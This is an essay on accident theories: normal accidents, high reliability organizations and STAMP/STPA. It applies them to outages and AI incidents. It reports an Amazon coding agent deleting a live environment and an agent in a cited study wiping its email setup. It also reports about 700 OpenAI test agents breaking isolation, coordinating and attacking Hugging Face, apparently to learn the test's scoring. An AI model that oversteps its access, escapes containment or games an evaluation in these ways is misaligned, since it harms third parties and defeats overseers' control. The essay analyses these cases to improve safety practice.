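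The companies disagree about what failed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, said of its routers, "They did not fail." IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* also quotes HPE's statement that "the device functioned as it was configured to by the installer". L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA blames an improper configuration and a bad installation. That finding comes from a preliminary analysis that officials are still evaluating.

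All three accounts could be true. A router can follow its settings exactly and still flood older equipment that can't handle those settings. Each account also suits whoever gives it. HPE sells the routers, L3Harris receives roughly $1 billion from the FAA for maintaining the network, and the FAA is asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old systems. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox likewise preferred operator error as the explanation.

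Perrow's four signs of a system accident fit this case well. The failed attempt in October looks like a warning now, but 68 similar routers had been installed elsewhere without trouble, so nobody thought the job risky. Several things went wrong together, including the fibre fault, the default setting and the mismatch between routers. The technician's decision to force the change became a serious error only once people knew its result. No single fault would obviously have grounded flights across a country.

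Ordinary mismanagement is also a reasonable explanation. The installation had already failed once, so the FAA should have found out why before trying again, and it could have done the work at night. Bedford and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy admit that the FAA was not monitoring the network well enough. Bedford compared the flood to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers swamp a system with requests, except that it came from inside. Network engineers have long known about such floods, which they call broadcast storms.

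Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. If the inquiry finds that the company knew about the incompatibility, the case for a system accident becomes much weaker. A system accident is more likely on present evidence, but nobody has explained why work in Arkansas set off a router in Texas. Jalopnik says AI doesn't appear to be to blame.

### Cloudflare's bot detector, November 2025

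Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up delivery. On 18 November 2025, it began returning error pages for many of these sites, including ChatGPT and the social network X. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, published a detailed account on the company's blog the same day.

The failure began with Bot Management, a service that uses a machine-learning model to detect whether a request comes from a person or a program. The model uses the request traits listed in a "feature file". Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on its network to keep the model current with new kinds of bot.

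At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database from which Cloudflare builds the file. The query that built the file requested a list of columns without specifying a database. It had previously had access to only one, but the change also gave it access to underlying tables, so it listed many features more than once. The software that handled web traffic had room for 200 features, and roughly 60 were in use. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed because it had no instructions for handling an oversized file.

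The symptoms then confused Cloudflare's engineers. The permission change was reaching the database machines gradually, so the network received either a good file or a bad one every five minutes and kept recovering and failing. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it ran on separate infrastructure. The engineers suspected a large attack and took about two hours to identify the feature file as the cause. Meanwhile, their debugging tools slowed the network further by using large amounts of processing power to record the errors. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06.

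The engineers struggled to understand the failure as it happened, although in hindsight each step led to the next, which might suggest a linear system. Four weaknesses had to combine: the vague query, the fixed limit, the missing instructions for an oversized file, and the practice of sending each new file everywhere at once. No hardware broke, and every program, including the one that crashed, ran as its code specified.

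Engineers already knew about this type of failure. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Cloudflare could have learned from that case to treat data files as cautiously as new programs. But it apparently had not noticed that its bot detector could take down the whole network, so this outage also counts as a system accident, though a more avoidable one than Microsoft's.

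AI was part of the system, but the model's classification errors did not cause the failure. A list of blocked addresses that grew too long could have done the same damage. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash, the detector gave every request a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked real visitors. Even there, the faulty file caused the wrong scores. AI contributed to the failure mainly because it needed fresh data every few minutes, which required a fast distribution route that could carry one error to every machine.

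### Waymo's cars in a dark city, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stood still in the streets, including at junctions, and the company suspended the service. AI was making the operating decisions in this case.

Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. They crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice, and the blackout caused a rush of these requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers while traffic built up around them.

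Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, each car requests help once an hour, and each request takes 36 seconds to answer. Ten people can answer all the requests. If a blackout raises the rate to five requests per car an hour, the company needs 50 people, and the ten on duty can answer only a fifth of the requests. The blackout is a common cause of requests that are normally independent, so a company that plans for them to arrive at different times will have too few staff when they arrive together.

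None of Waymo's own equipment seems to have failed. The cars recognized the dark traffic lights, and the staff answered as they were supposed to. The check was a precaution from the company's early days, and Waymo said it had worked in smaller outages. It was meant to add slack by bringing in a person, but a car stopped at a busy junction has little slack. Better mobile phone service or a larger staff might have helped, but so might letting the car go ahead by itself.

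This case is close to a system accident because the harm came from interactions among cars, staff and streets. But the definition requires several failures, and here there was only one, the power cut that put out the traffic lights. Waymo had also anticipated dark traffic lights and the need for human help, but it misjudged how many cars would need help at once. That makes this a design failure, specifically one of capacity, which the company could have found by multiplying the size of its fleet by the number of help requests each car might send.

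### Amazon and its coding agent, December 2025

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, an Amazon AI coding agent, had caused an interruption of about 13 hours at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to its sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption was much smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted a large part of the internet and did not involve Kiro.

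Amazon replied publicly that the interruption affected one service, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It blamed "user error" and a misconfigured role, meaning someone had given an account more access than it should have had. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

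The two accounts disagree about blame more than about events. Amazon is right that excessive access was necessary for the accident, and that a careless engineer with the same access could have done the same damage. But its argument leaves out how likely an agent is to do that damage compared with an engineer. An experienced engineer asked to fix a small problem will rarely start by deleting everything. The agent that Shapira and colleagues studied took a similarly drastic step when it reset its whole email setup to get rid of one message. If agents choose drastic remedies more often than people do, giving them the same access is more dangerous, and "user error" is only part of the explanation.

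Either way, this was a failure of permissions. Computer security specialists have taught since the 1970s that each program should get only the access it needs. The agent could delete the environment without approval, so nobody could easily have stopped it. But the consequences were easy to follow, because deleting an environment stops the service that runs on it.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

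In July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, a group of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

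Isolation limits how many interactions an evaluator must consider. If 1,200 agents work alone, an evaluator can study one of them and multiply the result. If any two can exchange messages, there are 719,400 possible pairs, and one agent's idea can reach all the others. The evaluators were therefore running a much more complex system than they thought they had designed.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, so there were days in which to intervene. But OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Having time to intervene does little to help operators if they don't know that something is happening, as the crew at Three Mile Island also learned.

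The unplanned communication and the failure of more than one barrier support calling this a system accident, as does the fact that no single agent's behaviour explains the result. However, Perrow wrote about failures that coincide by chance. These agents were looking for a way through, and a determined search will find a weakness that chance might not expose for years. The general danger was also already known, because keeping a model inside its test environment is a long-standing concern in AI safety.

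The second reading fits the break-in somewhat better, because the break-in looks like a failure of containment and so of permissions, but the first better fits the coordination among agents. Perrow's categories can't show which reading is right, because he assumed that the parts of a system have no aims of their own.

### Which cases qualify

| Case | Unplanned interaction | Time to intervene | What failed | Role of AI | Type known before | Classification |
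|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Yes | Under two hours once servers began to fail | Gateway software and partitions | None in the cause | Yes | System accident |
| Air traffic ground stop | Yes, partly unexplained | Little for the network, enough for the aircraft | Fibre line; the router is in dispute | None found | Yes | Disputed, probably a system accident |
| Cloudflare | Yes | Minutes | Traffic software crashed | Needed the data file | Yes | System accident |
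| Waymo | Yes, after a single failure | Little at each junction | City power supply | Made the driving decisions | Yes | Failure of design |
| Amazon | Hardly any | None without an approval step | Access settings | Chose the deletion, by press accounts | Yes | Failure of permissions |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Days, but OpenAI didn't know | Isolation of the agents | Carried out the attack | In outline | Disputed |

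More facts, such as what L3Harris knew about the two types of router, could settle the dispute over the ground stop. They would help less with the Hugging Face case, where the disagreement is about whether agents that pursue a goal together count as parts that fail together.

The other verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the definition. If the general type of failure has to be new, none of the six qualifies, which is consistent with Hopkins's view that the theory covers very few accidents. Nearly all qualify if it is enough that nobody predicted the exact sequence, but then the term is no longer useful. A more sensible test is what the operators knew about their own system, though applying it relies on what they choose to publish.

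AI decisions played no part in the Microsoft outage and hardly any in Cloudflare's. They mattered far more at Waymo, Amazon and Hugging Face, where the main weaknesses were too few staff, too much access and poor isolation. Six cases can't show how common either pattern is, especially since these drew attention for being large, embarrassing or unusually well explained.

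## High reliability organizations

In several of the recent failures, someone had a chance to act earlier. A technician had already failed once to install the FAA's router in Arkansas, and Amazon could have required a second person's approval before its agent deleted anything. Perrow would expect people in a complex, tightly coupled system to miss such chances sooner or later. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. In the 1980s they began to study what they called high reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. They thought people in these organizations had learned to stop small failures from combining, even where the technology left little room for error.

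### On the flight deck

The group studied American air traffic control, the Pacific Gas & Electric power grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) concentrates on the carriers, where the group found the most extreme conditions. One senior officer asked the researchers to imagine San Francisco airport reduced to a single short runway that rocks from side to side, with aircraft taking off and landing at the same time. The surface is wet with salt water and oil, live bombs lie about, and half the crew have never seen an aircraft close up.

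The power company and the air traffic controllers relied on long training, careful selection and stable teams. Controllers also kept wide safety margins, such as five miles between aircraft. The carriers lacked most of this. Half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months. The manuals covered individual tasks but not how to fit them together, and probably nobody in the Navy knew all the tasks.

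Rochlin and colleagues credit the ships' safety partly to crew turnover, since a more settled crew might have grown complacent. Because newcomers kept arriving, training never stopped, and nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another. Young officers questioned the routines, while long-serving chief petty officers, who moved between similar ships, defended them.

The crew also checked one another constantly. A landing aircraft hooks a cable on the deck, and four engines below control how hard the cables brake. The crew must set each engine for the weight and speed of the next aircraft. Too heavy a setting can pull the hook off, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in, and two stations repeat the settings. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners waited for something that didn't fit more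 than they followed the conversation. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had taken 250,000 landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

If twelve listeners each notice a wrong setting only half the time, and do so independently, all twelve will miss it about once in 4,000 times. But if someone announces the wrong type of aircraft and everyone checks the setting against that announcement, all twelve will approve the wrong setting. The Navy reduced this kind of common-cause failure by having separate teams set the four engines in separate compartments. A single mistake could then affect all four only if it came from the control tower, which had further checks.

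The ships also kept slack in their staffing. Some units normally worked below capacity so that they could take over the tasks of a unit that failed. The pool of ten servers could no longer do this after losing its first server. Most officers knew several jobs besides their own.

### Five habits of attention

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld gave the theory its best-known form in 1999. Earlier researchers had mostly listed the conditions in which reliable organizations work, while these three asked what people in them do from moment to moment. According to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, which summarizes their paper, they found five habits that together keep an organization alert. The accident at Three Mile Island provides examples of the problems each habit might catch.

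Preoccupation with failure is the habit of treating every lapse or near miss as information about the whole system, and a long run of success as a danger. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout from the Finnish transport agency, describes it as a chronic worry that errors are already present in the day's work. Managers with this worry would have asked whether the valve that stuck at Davis-Besse could stick in their own plant. They might also have repaired the slight leak that made a hot drain pipe seem normal.

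Reluctance to simplify means continuing to consider more than one explanation. Reliable organizations hire people with different backgrounds and encourage them to double-check one another. The crew at Three Mile Island concluded that the system was too full. A colleague whose job was to doubt this could have pointed out that the pressure was falling.

Sensitivity to operations means keeping a shared, current picture of what the system is doing. Some people monitor the whole system and check whether its behaviour is consistent with its inputs. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were adding a thousand gallons of water a minute while the pressure dropped, which should have suggested that water was escaping.

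Commitment to resilience starts from the assumption that some surprises will get past an organisation's defences. Teams practise using familiar procedures in new combinations, and people with relevant knowledge form a group to work on a problem, then disband. The staff at Three Mile Island eventually improvised well, cooling the core with pumps meant for another purpose.

The remaining habit is now usually called deference to expertise, though Weick and colleagues first called it underspecification of structures. Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. By one of Frederick's two accounts, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the backup valve. A crew that had asked someone new to look at the problem sooner might have saved the core.

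These habits are easy to apply in hindsight, when everybody knows which warning mattered. But Weick and colleagues also make the stronger claim that alert people understand more of a system's complexity, and that they loosen its coupling because they treat the technology as something they can interrupt and redirect. If so, an organization can change where its system falls on Perrow's chart.

All five habits depend on people speaking up. The Field Guide mentions a sailor who won a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded every aircraft on the ship. It also cites Edmondson's 1996 finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. A low number of reports can therefore be a sign that people are not speaking up.

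### Moving authority to the person who knows

On the carriers, Rochlin and colleagues saw crews switch between central command and local discretion, which Perrow doubted one organization could combine. The formal hierarchy was steep, and the researchers had expected a ship run by orders and salutes, but during flight operations people of different ranks worked more like colleagues. They planned the next day's flying by arguing over the telephone, and a senior officer stepped in only when they reached an impasse. One officer compared these arrangements to overlays that the crew placed on the formal structure as the task required.

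A sailor on an aircraft carrier who may call off a landing has a duty to do so when it looks unsafe, and can suspend all flight operations without asking anyone. Superiors may review the decision later, but they don't punish a mistake, and they often congratulate the sailor publicly if the decision was right. Leaders do much of their work in advance, through training that gives everyone the same idea of what is dangerous, so decisions that sailors make separately and in a hurry are more likely to be consistent.

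High reliability theory answers Perrow well where people can tell who has the relevant knowledge. It works less well when the person with authority misunderstands the equipment. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had got used to running the ship's navigation system in a backup mode, partly because he couldn't understand some of its automatic functions. That mode removed safeguards and let several stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about who controlled what. The captain was using the freedom to work around procedures that high reliability theorists value.

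### What a good record proves

Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any surviving organization would pass this test. A plant that could explode at any second has 86,400 chances to do so each day, so it would pass even if it exploded daily. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a given time, and they say that carrier landings have a relatively high rate, though they give no figure. The famous record of the carrier *Enterprise* covers only one kind of error.

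Counting accidents per landing or per flight would fix the definition. Some researchers instead now refer to organizations that *seek* reliability, whatever their record. This is more modest but makes the theory harder to test, since an organization can seek reliability and still have a disaster.

A more serious problem is that the researchers chose organizations with good safety records and then looked for habits they had in common. Leveson and colleagues point out that this can't show that the habits made the organizations safe, because organizations that failed may have had the same ones. Perrow made a similar complaint about accident investigators, who visit only plants that had accidents. A fair test would measure the habits at many plants first and count the accidents afterwards.

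*Organizing for Reliability* notes that the researchers studied subunits of organizations, which may not represent the whole. Besides launching and landing aircraft, a carrier has to navigate, handle weapons and feed six thousand people. In the ground stop of November 2026, for example, the FAA's controllers landed every aircraft safely while another part of the agency was struggling to run its network.

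#### Were the systems dangerous in Perrow's sense?

Dulac and colleagues argue that the most important flaw in high reliability theory is that the systems it studied were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, with few and carefully controlled handovers between them. Wide spacing between aircraft leaves time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its planes or send them elsewhere. La Porte and Paula Consolini also wrote that people in high reliability organizations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", whereas nobody fully knows the interactions in the systems Perrow calls complex. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safety of the systems studied supports Perrow's theory.

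They are right about air traffic control, but the flight deck was less simple than they suggest. When one of the Berkeley researchers tried out the model that crews use to plan where aircraft stand, he or she jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard. The Navy also tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the *Carl Vinson*. To work as intended, ZOG needed almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, which Rochlin and colleagues thought nearly impossible to supply. The crew could know their machines very well without anyone knowing how thousands of tasks fitted together.

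An organization also chose the spacing between aircraft. Defenders of high reliability theory can reasonably count that as a success for good organization, though this means accepting Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling.

#### Safety when the schedule slips

Leveson and colleagues argue that the organizations in these studies seldom had to choose between safety and output. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel a day's flying with few consequences. They contrast this with NASA, which, before the *Columbia* accident, gave Space Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline. Dulac and colleagues add that the Shuttle, which had just over 4,000 critical components, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

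Rochlin and colleagues did find such conflicts on the carriers. Packing more aircraft onto the deck made a ship more powerful and more dangerous. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea, and the risks visibly rose. The researchers also warned that the Navy was reluctant to admit it wasn't ready.

Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding of the *Enterprise* as evidence that combat harms reliability, but the ship was not in combat when it ran onto a rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought the cause may partly have been an exercise that combined two usually held separately. This supports the objection more than an accident in combat would, because it suggests that a crowded schedule is enough to make a highly reliable crew less reliable.

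*Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) argues that researchers have oversimplified the processes that undermine their own recommendations. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* finds a gap between theory and practice in air traffic control, one of the original models of a high reliability organization.

### Sagan and the nuclear near misses

Sagan had compared the two theories a decade before he wrote about guards, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He worked out what each theory would predict about the organizations that controlled American nuclear weapons, then searched military records for near misses. He meant this to be a hard test for Perrow's theory, because these organizations had money, discipline and constant training, and had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident.

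Scott Sagan found many near misses, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba because its staff were running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. A training tape also contributed to the false alert of 1979, so the military had apparently not learned to keep practice data away from live warnings.

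In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been monitoring the early warning radar there so that commanders would know whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack or a broken line. If a bomb had gone off and destroyed the radar, the accident could have looked just like the attack the bomber was there to confirm, so the backup had created a way for the warning system to fail.

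Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Redundancy had caused some of the danger, and organizations often hid their near misses or explained them away because admitting them brought blame. He didn't claim that an accidental war was likely in any given year. Leveson and colleagues observe that the same stories can show either that the country was lucky or that its system was well defended. In some cases the details help to show which. At Volk Field an alert officer improvised, as high reliability theorists would hope. At Thule the design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion, and alertness could not have helped once the aircraft was falling.

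### Software that fails its operators

Military software offers a test of normal accident theory and high reliability theory in a setting closer to AI. Ding examines four operations and argues that both theories start their analysis too late, with how armed forces use a system, and neglect how contractors designed it.

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Their screens showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. An engineer on the project had pushed unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this. The crew had only four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision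 to fire. After the disaster the Navy adopted high reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers, but Ding thinks that even a very experienced crew could have struggled with those screens in combat.

The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a quarter of its 12 engagements. High reliability theorists would attribute these to the crews' inexperience and excessive trust in the computer. But exercises had already shown that the system was poor at telling friends from enemies, and in one case the crew had about a minute to decide. More practice would not have given the crews more time or better information.

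Ding's remaining case is a success from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the US Air Force's planning software began to fail under the number of flights, its in-house programmers repaired it within 12 hours, testing each change on a copy first while liaison officers passed on what users needed. Ding doubts that high reliability theory can explain this, since a 17-day operation allowed no time for continuous learning. That seems too narrow a reading of the theory, because a team that forms around a problem and improvises with the people closest to it is showing what Weick and colleagues called commitment to resilience.

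Three accidents and one success can't show how often either kind of development leads to trouble, but they do suggest that the organization that has to be reliable includes the developers. With AI, that organization may include one company that trains a model, another that builds it into a product, and a hospital or utility that uses the product.

### AI laboratories, habit by habit

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) made an early case for applying the theory to AI. It argues that wherever errors could be catastrophic, the people and the AI system must work together as a high reliability organization. The software should also follow some of the practices of these organizations, by monitoring itself and the people it works with for anomalies and by referring problems beyond its abilities to the right person. It should also combine varied models,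 in case one contains a serious error. This last suggestion looks weaker now that researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

He also warns against using AI where the surrounding organization can't be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and received 2,451 false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten were wrong. A careful team could check the roughly 180 alarms at each event, but an officer whose body camera raises an alarm while they are facing someone who may be armed can't check it.

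#### Reporting and explaining failures

Companies that build or use AI have shown some preoccupation with failure, mostly after the damage was public. Cloudflare explained its outage in detail the same day, and METR reported on the Hugging Face break-in the month after it happened. A carrier crew will ground its aircraft if one tool is missing. A laboratory that was equally cautious would stop a test because one agent had received a message that should not have been able to reach it. The nursing study suggests that a laboratory with many incident reports may be more careful than one with none, so a regulator that ranked laboratories by the number of reports would discourage reporting.

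High reliability organizations distrust simple explanations like the one Amazon gave when it attributed a deletion by its agent to "user error". OpenAI's evaluators also relied on a simple assumption, that the agents were isolated. Someone whose job was to question that assumption might have looked for messages between them.

Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory could raise such doubts before an accident. They would need access to the raw test records, and their jobs would need to be secure if they reported something unwelcome. They would also need to analyze those records without relying on the laboratory's own models, or they might share the laboratory's blind spots.

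#### Knowing what is happening, and stopping it

OpenAI's conduct during the break-in is hardest to reconcile with sensitivity to operations. The company took a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents had probably carried it out, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew would learn much sooner that its own aircraft had taken off.

A pause in training is the closest a laboratory can come to suspending flight operations. What a pause shows about the organization depends on who can call it. If only executives can call one, and only after an incident, it may limit the damage but won't catch an interaction early. Under deference to expertise, a junior engineer could stop a run on suspicion without being penalized for being wrong. Stopping is harder after release, because switching off a model that clinics and banks depend on causes an outage.

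Commercial pressure is the clearest difference between AI laboratories and the Berkeley group's examples. A laboratory that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that didn't wait, while an aircraft carrier that cancels a day's flying in peacetime loses some practice. This makes NASA before the *Columbia* accident a closer comparison than the *Enterprise*. A few public incidents can't establish how laboratories behave on ordinary days, but the break-in alone is evidence against calling them high reliability organizations.

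### When failures spread in seconds

A sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing in a moment because the sailor is already watching, the danger is visible, and calling off the landing is nearly always safe. These conditions are often all absent when software fails, as Microsoft's engineers found.

The amount of information is another difficulty. If 1,200 agents each sent one message a minute and a person could read one every ten seconds, reading them all would take 200 people. Each person would see only one message in 200, so they might all miss a plan spread over several messages.

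People can instead decide beforehand what counts as abnormal and let a machine stop the process. Dietterich also proposes that AI systems monitor the human team for complacency, overconfidence and hubris, and have the power to halt operations. This could help where halting is safe. But Waymo's cars blocked junctions because they stopped and waited, and a monitor that can halt a power grid is another safety device that may act at the wrong time.

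The better argument for attentiveness is that fast failures often begin slowly. Microsoft's defect had been in place for more than three months, and about three weeks passed between the two attempts to install the router in Arkansas. No operator could have reacted fast enough to stop the final collapse in either case, but an organization that worried about small anomalies had weeks to find one. The five habits can therefore help even with very fast systems, but only if the early signs are visible, and Microsoft's load tests had shown nothing wrong.

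### Learning a technology that keeps changing

The habits also require knowledge of the equipment. Leveson and colleagues note that aircraft carriers had gone through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, and that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30. Their staff could learn from long experience with the same equipment. Developers of large AI models have much less time to learn about each model because they may replace it within months. A lesson about how one model fails may not apply to the next, and a company that rents a model may not control when it changes.

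Rochlin and colleagues describe how the US Navy moved after 1946 from propeller aircraft on straight decks to jets on angled ones, with new landing systems and radar. No book explained how to combine all this, so crews learned it at sea. A way of training and checking that didn't depend on any one aircraft lasted through these changes, and AI companies could develop something similar. The learning was dangerous, though. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written guidelines a book of historical errors, and they expected the Soviet navy to lose lives as it learned to operate its own large carrier.

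After a refit, a Navy carrier's crew spends many weeks handling single aircraft, then gradually adds more until it can manage a full deck. Infrastructure operators could apply this practice fairly directly when they introduce a new AI model, starting with light loads and tasks that people can easily undo. They would have to repeat the process whenever the model changed, however, and the Navy itself cut preparation time when money was short.

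## Accidents in which no component fails

Perrow and the high reliability researchers disagree about whether good organizations can prevent accidents, but both mostly assume that an accident starts when something or someone fails. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this assumption is out of date. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, and accidents happen when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, even if every part meets its specification.

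The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the weapons software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody involved in the test knew about the substitution, and no part of the aircraft had broken.

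### From failures to control

Engineers usually analyze a complex system by taking it apart, studying the pieces and adding up the results. This works for weight, because a wheel weighs the same on a scale as it does on an aircraft. It works for safety only if the parts behave the same alone as together and don't affect one another through feedback loops or other indirect routes. Leveson and Thomas think these conditions held well enough for older electromechanical machines but often don't for systems that rely on software.

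Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, acts on a process and uses feedback to build a *process model*, a picture of the process's state. The controller's job is to enforce constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or the controller doesn't enforce one, often because its model no longer matches the process. In STAMP, control also includes physical barriers, maintenance, laws and insurance.

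Under this model, the causes of an accident can include a sensible decision based on outdated information as well as a broken valve. The model is therefore broader than Perrow's definition of a system accident, which requires several failures. The junctions blocked by Waymo cars after a single failure fit the model because nothing limited how many cars could wait for help at once.

The wider model avoids arguments about what counts as a failure, but it is hard to falsify, because after almost any accident an investigator can name a constraint that nobody enforced. Its value depends on whether it helps people find the missing constraints before an accident.

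### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which stopped transmitting, as planned, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The cause can't be certain because the lander sent no data during its descent. The Special Review Board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, examined 33 possible failures in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) and had little doubt about which one was responsible.

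Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The software accepted two successive readings as a landing, and it took 100 readings a second, so a signal of about a hundredth of a second could be enough. It stored the false landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface, where it was due to start using the sensors. The lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

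Dulac and colleagues say that the spacecraft's legs and software both performed correctly, but that the designers did not account for the interaction between them. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes the accident as a fault in a control loop, in which false feedback gave the computer incorrect information about where the spacecraft was. The command to stop the engines would have been correct if the spacecraft had been on the ground.

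The JPL board, however, wrote that the software was intended to ignore early signals but "was not properly implemented". According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the mission's high-level requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was near the surface, partly because of possible false signals. But NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) states that neither the software specification nor the test plans required a check that the software could withstand such signals. The software therefore seems to have met its own specification but violated the mission's requirements, so whether it counts as a failed component depends on which of the two is used to judge it.

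After losing another Mars spacecraft that September, JPL had asked more than 50 senior experts to draw up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a bad outcome to the events that could cause it. The experts, whose report is dated two days before the landing, listed a premature signal from the touchdown sensors among those events. After Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described its software and testing to them, they had no concerns.

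A full-scale test should have exposed the problem. Spaceflight Now reports that Lockheed Martin had wired the sensors wrongly for that test, so they gave no signals, and that engineers corrected the wiring without repeating the test. When they later tested a similar lander, the sensors tripped in four out of five attempts. The accident fits Leveson's model well, but managers also had three chances to catch the problem, in the specification, the test and the fault tree. They had to deliver the lander for about half the cost of an earlier mission.

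### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety concerns what happens to people and property when all the parts operate together. A system can have either one without the other.

An Airbus A320 crashed in Warsaw in 1993 even though its software worked exactly as designed. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the software allowed it only after signs that the aircraft had landed. According to Thomas (2018), those signs were a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In a crosswind, the aircraft touched down on one side first and its wheels slid on the wet runway, so reverse thrust came on nine seconds late. Two people died. Airbus later reduced the required load to 2 tons.

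A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks is safe without being reliable. If the wiring breaks ten times a year, the signal will delay many trains for no reason, but it won't send one into the path of another.

The software registered a landing too late in Warsaw and too early on Mars. More reliable sensors of the same kind would not have determined how much evidence the software should require, because that depends on the runway, the wind and the harm each mistake could do. A part that is safe in one system may also be dangerous in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts that Boeing told regulators a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. AI benchmarks likewise can't establish that a model will be safe in a particular system, because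 they test the model apart from that system.

### STPA in a worked example

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find missing constraints before an accident. Engineers can begin the analysis while a system is still a rough idea and refine it as the design becomes more detailed.

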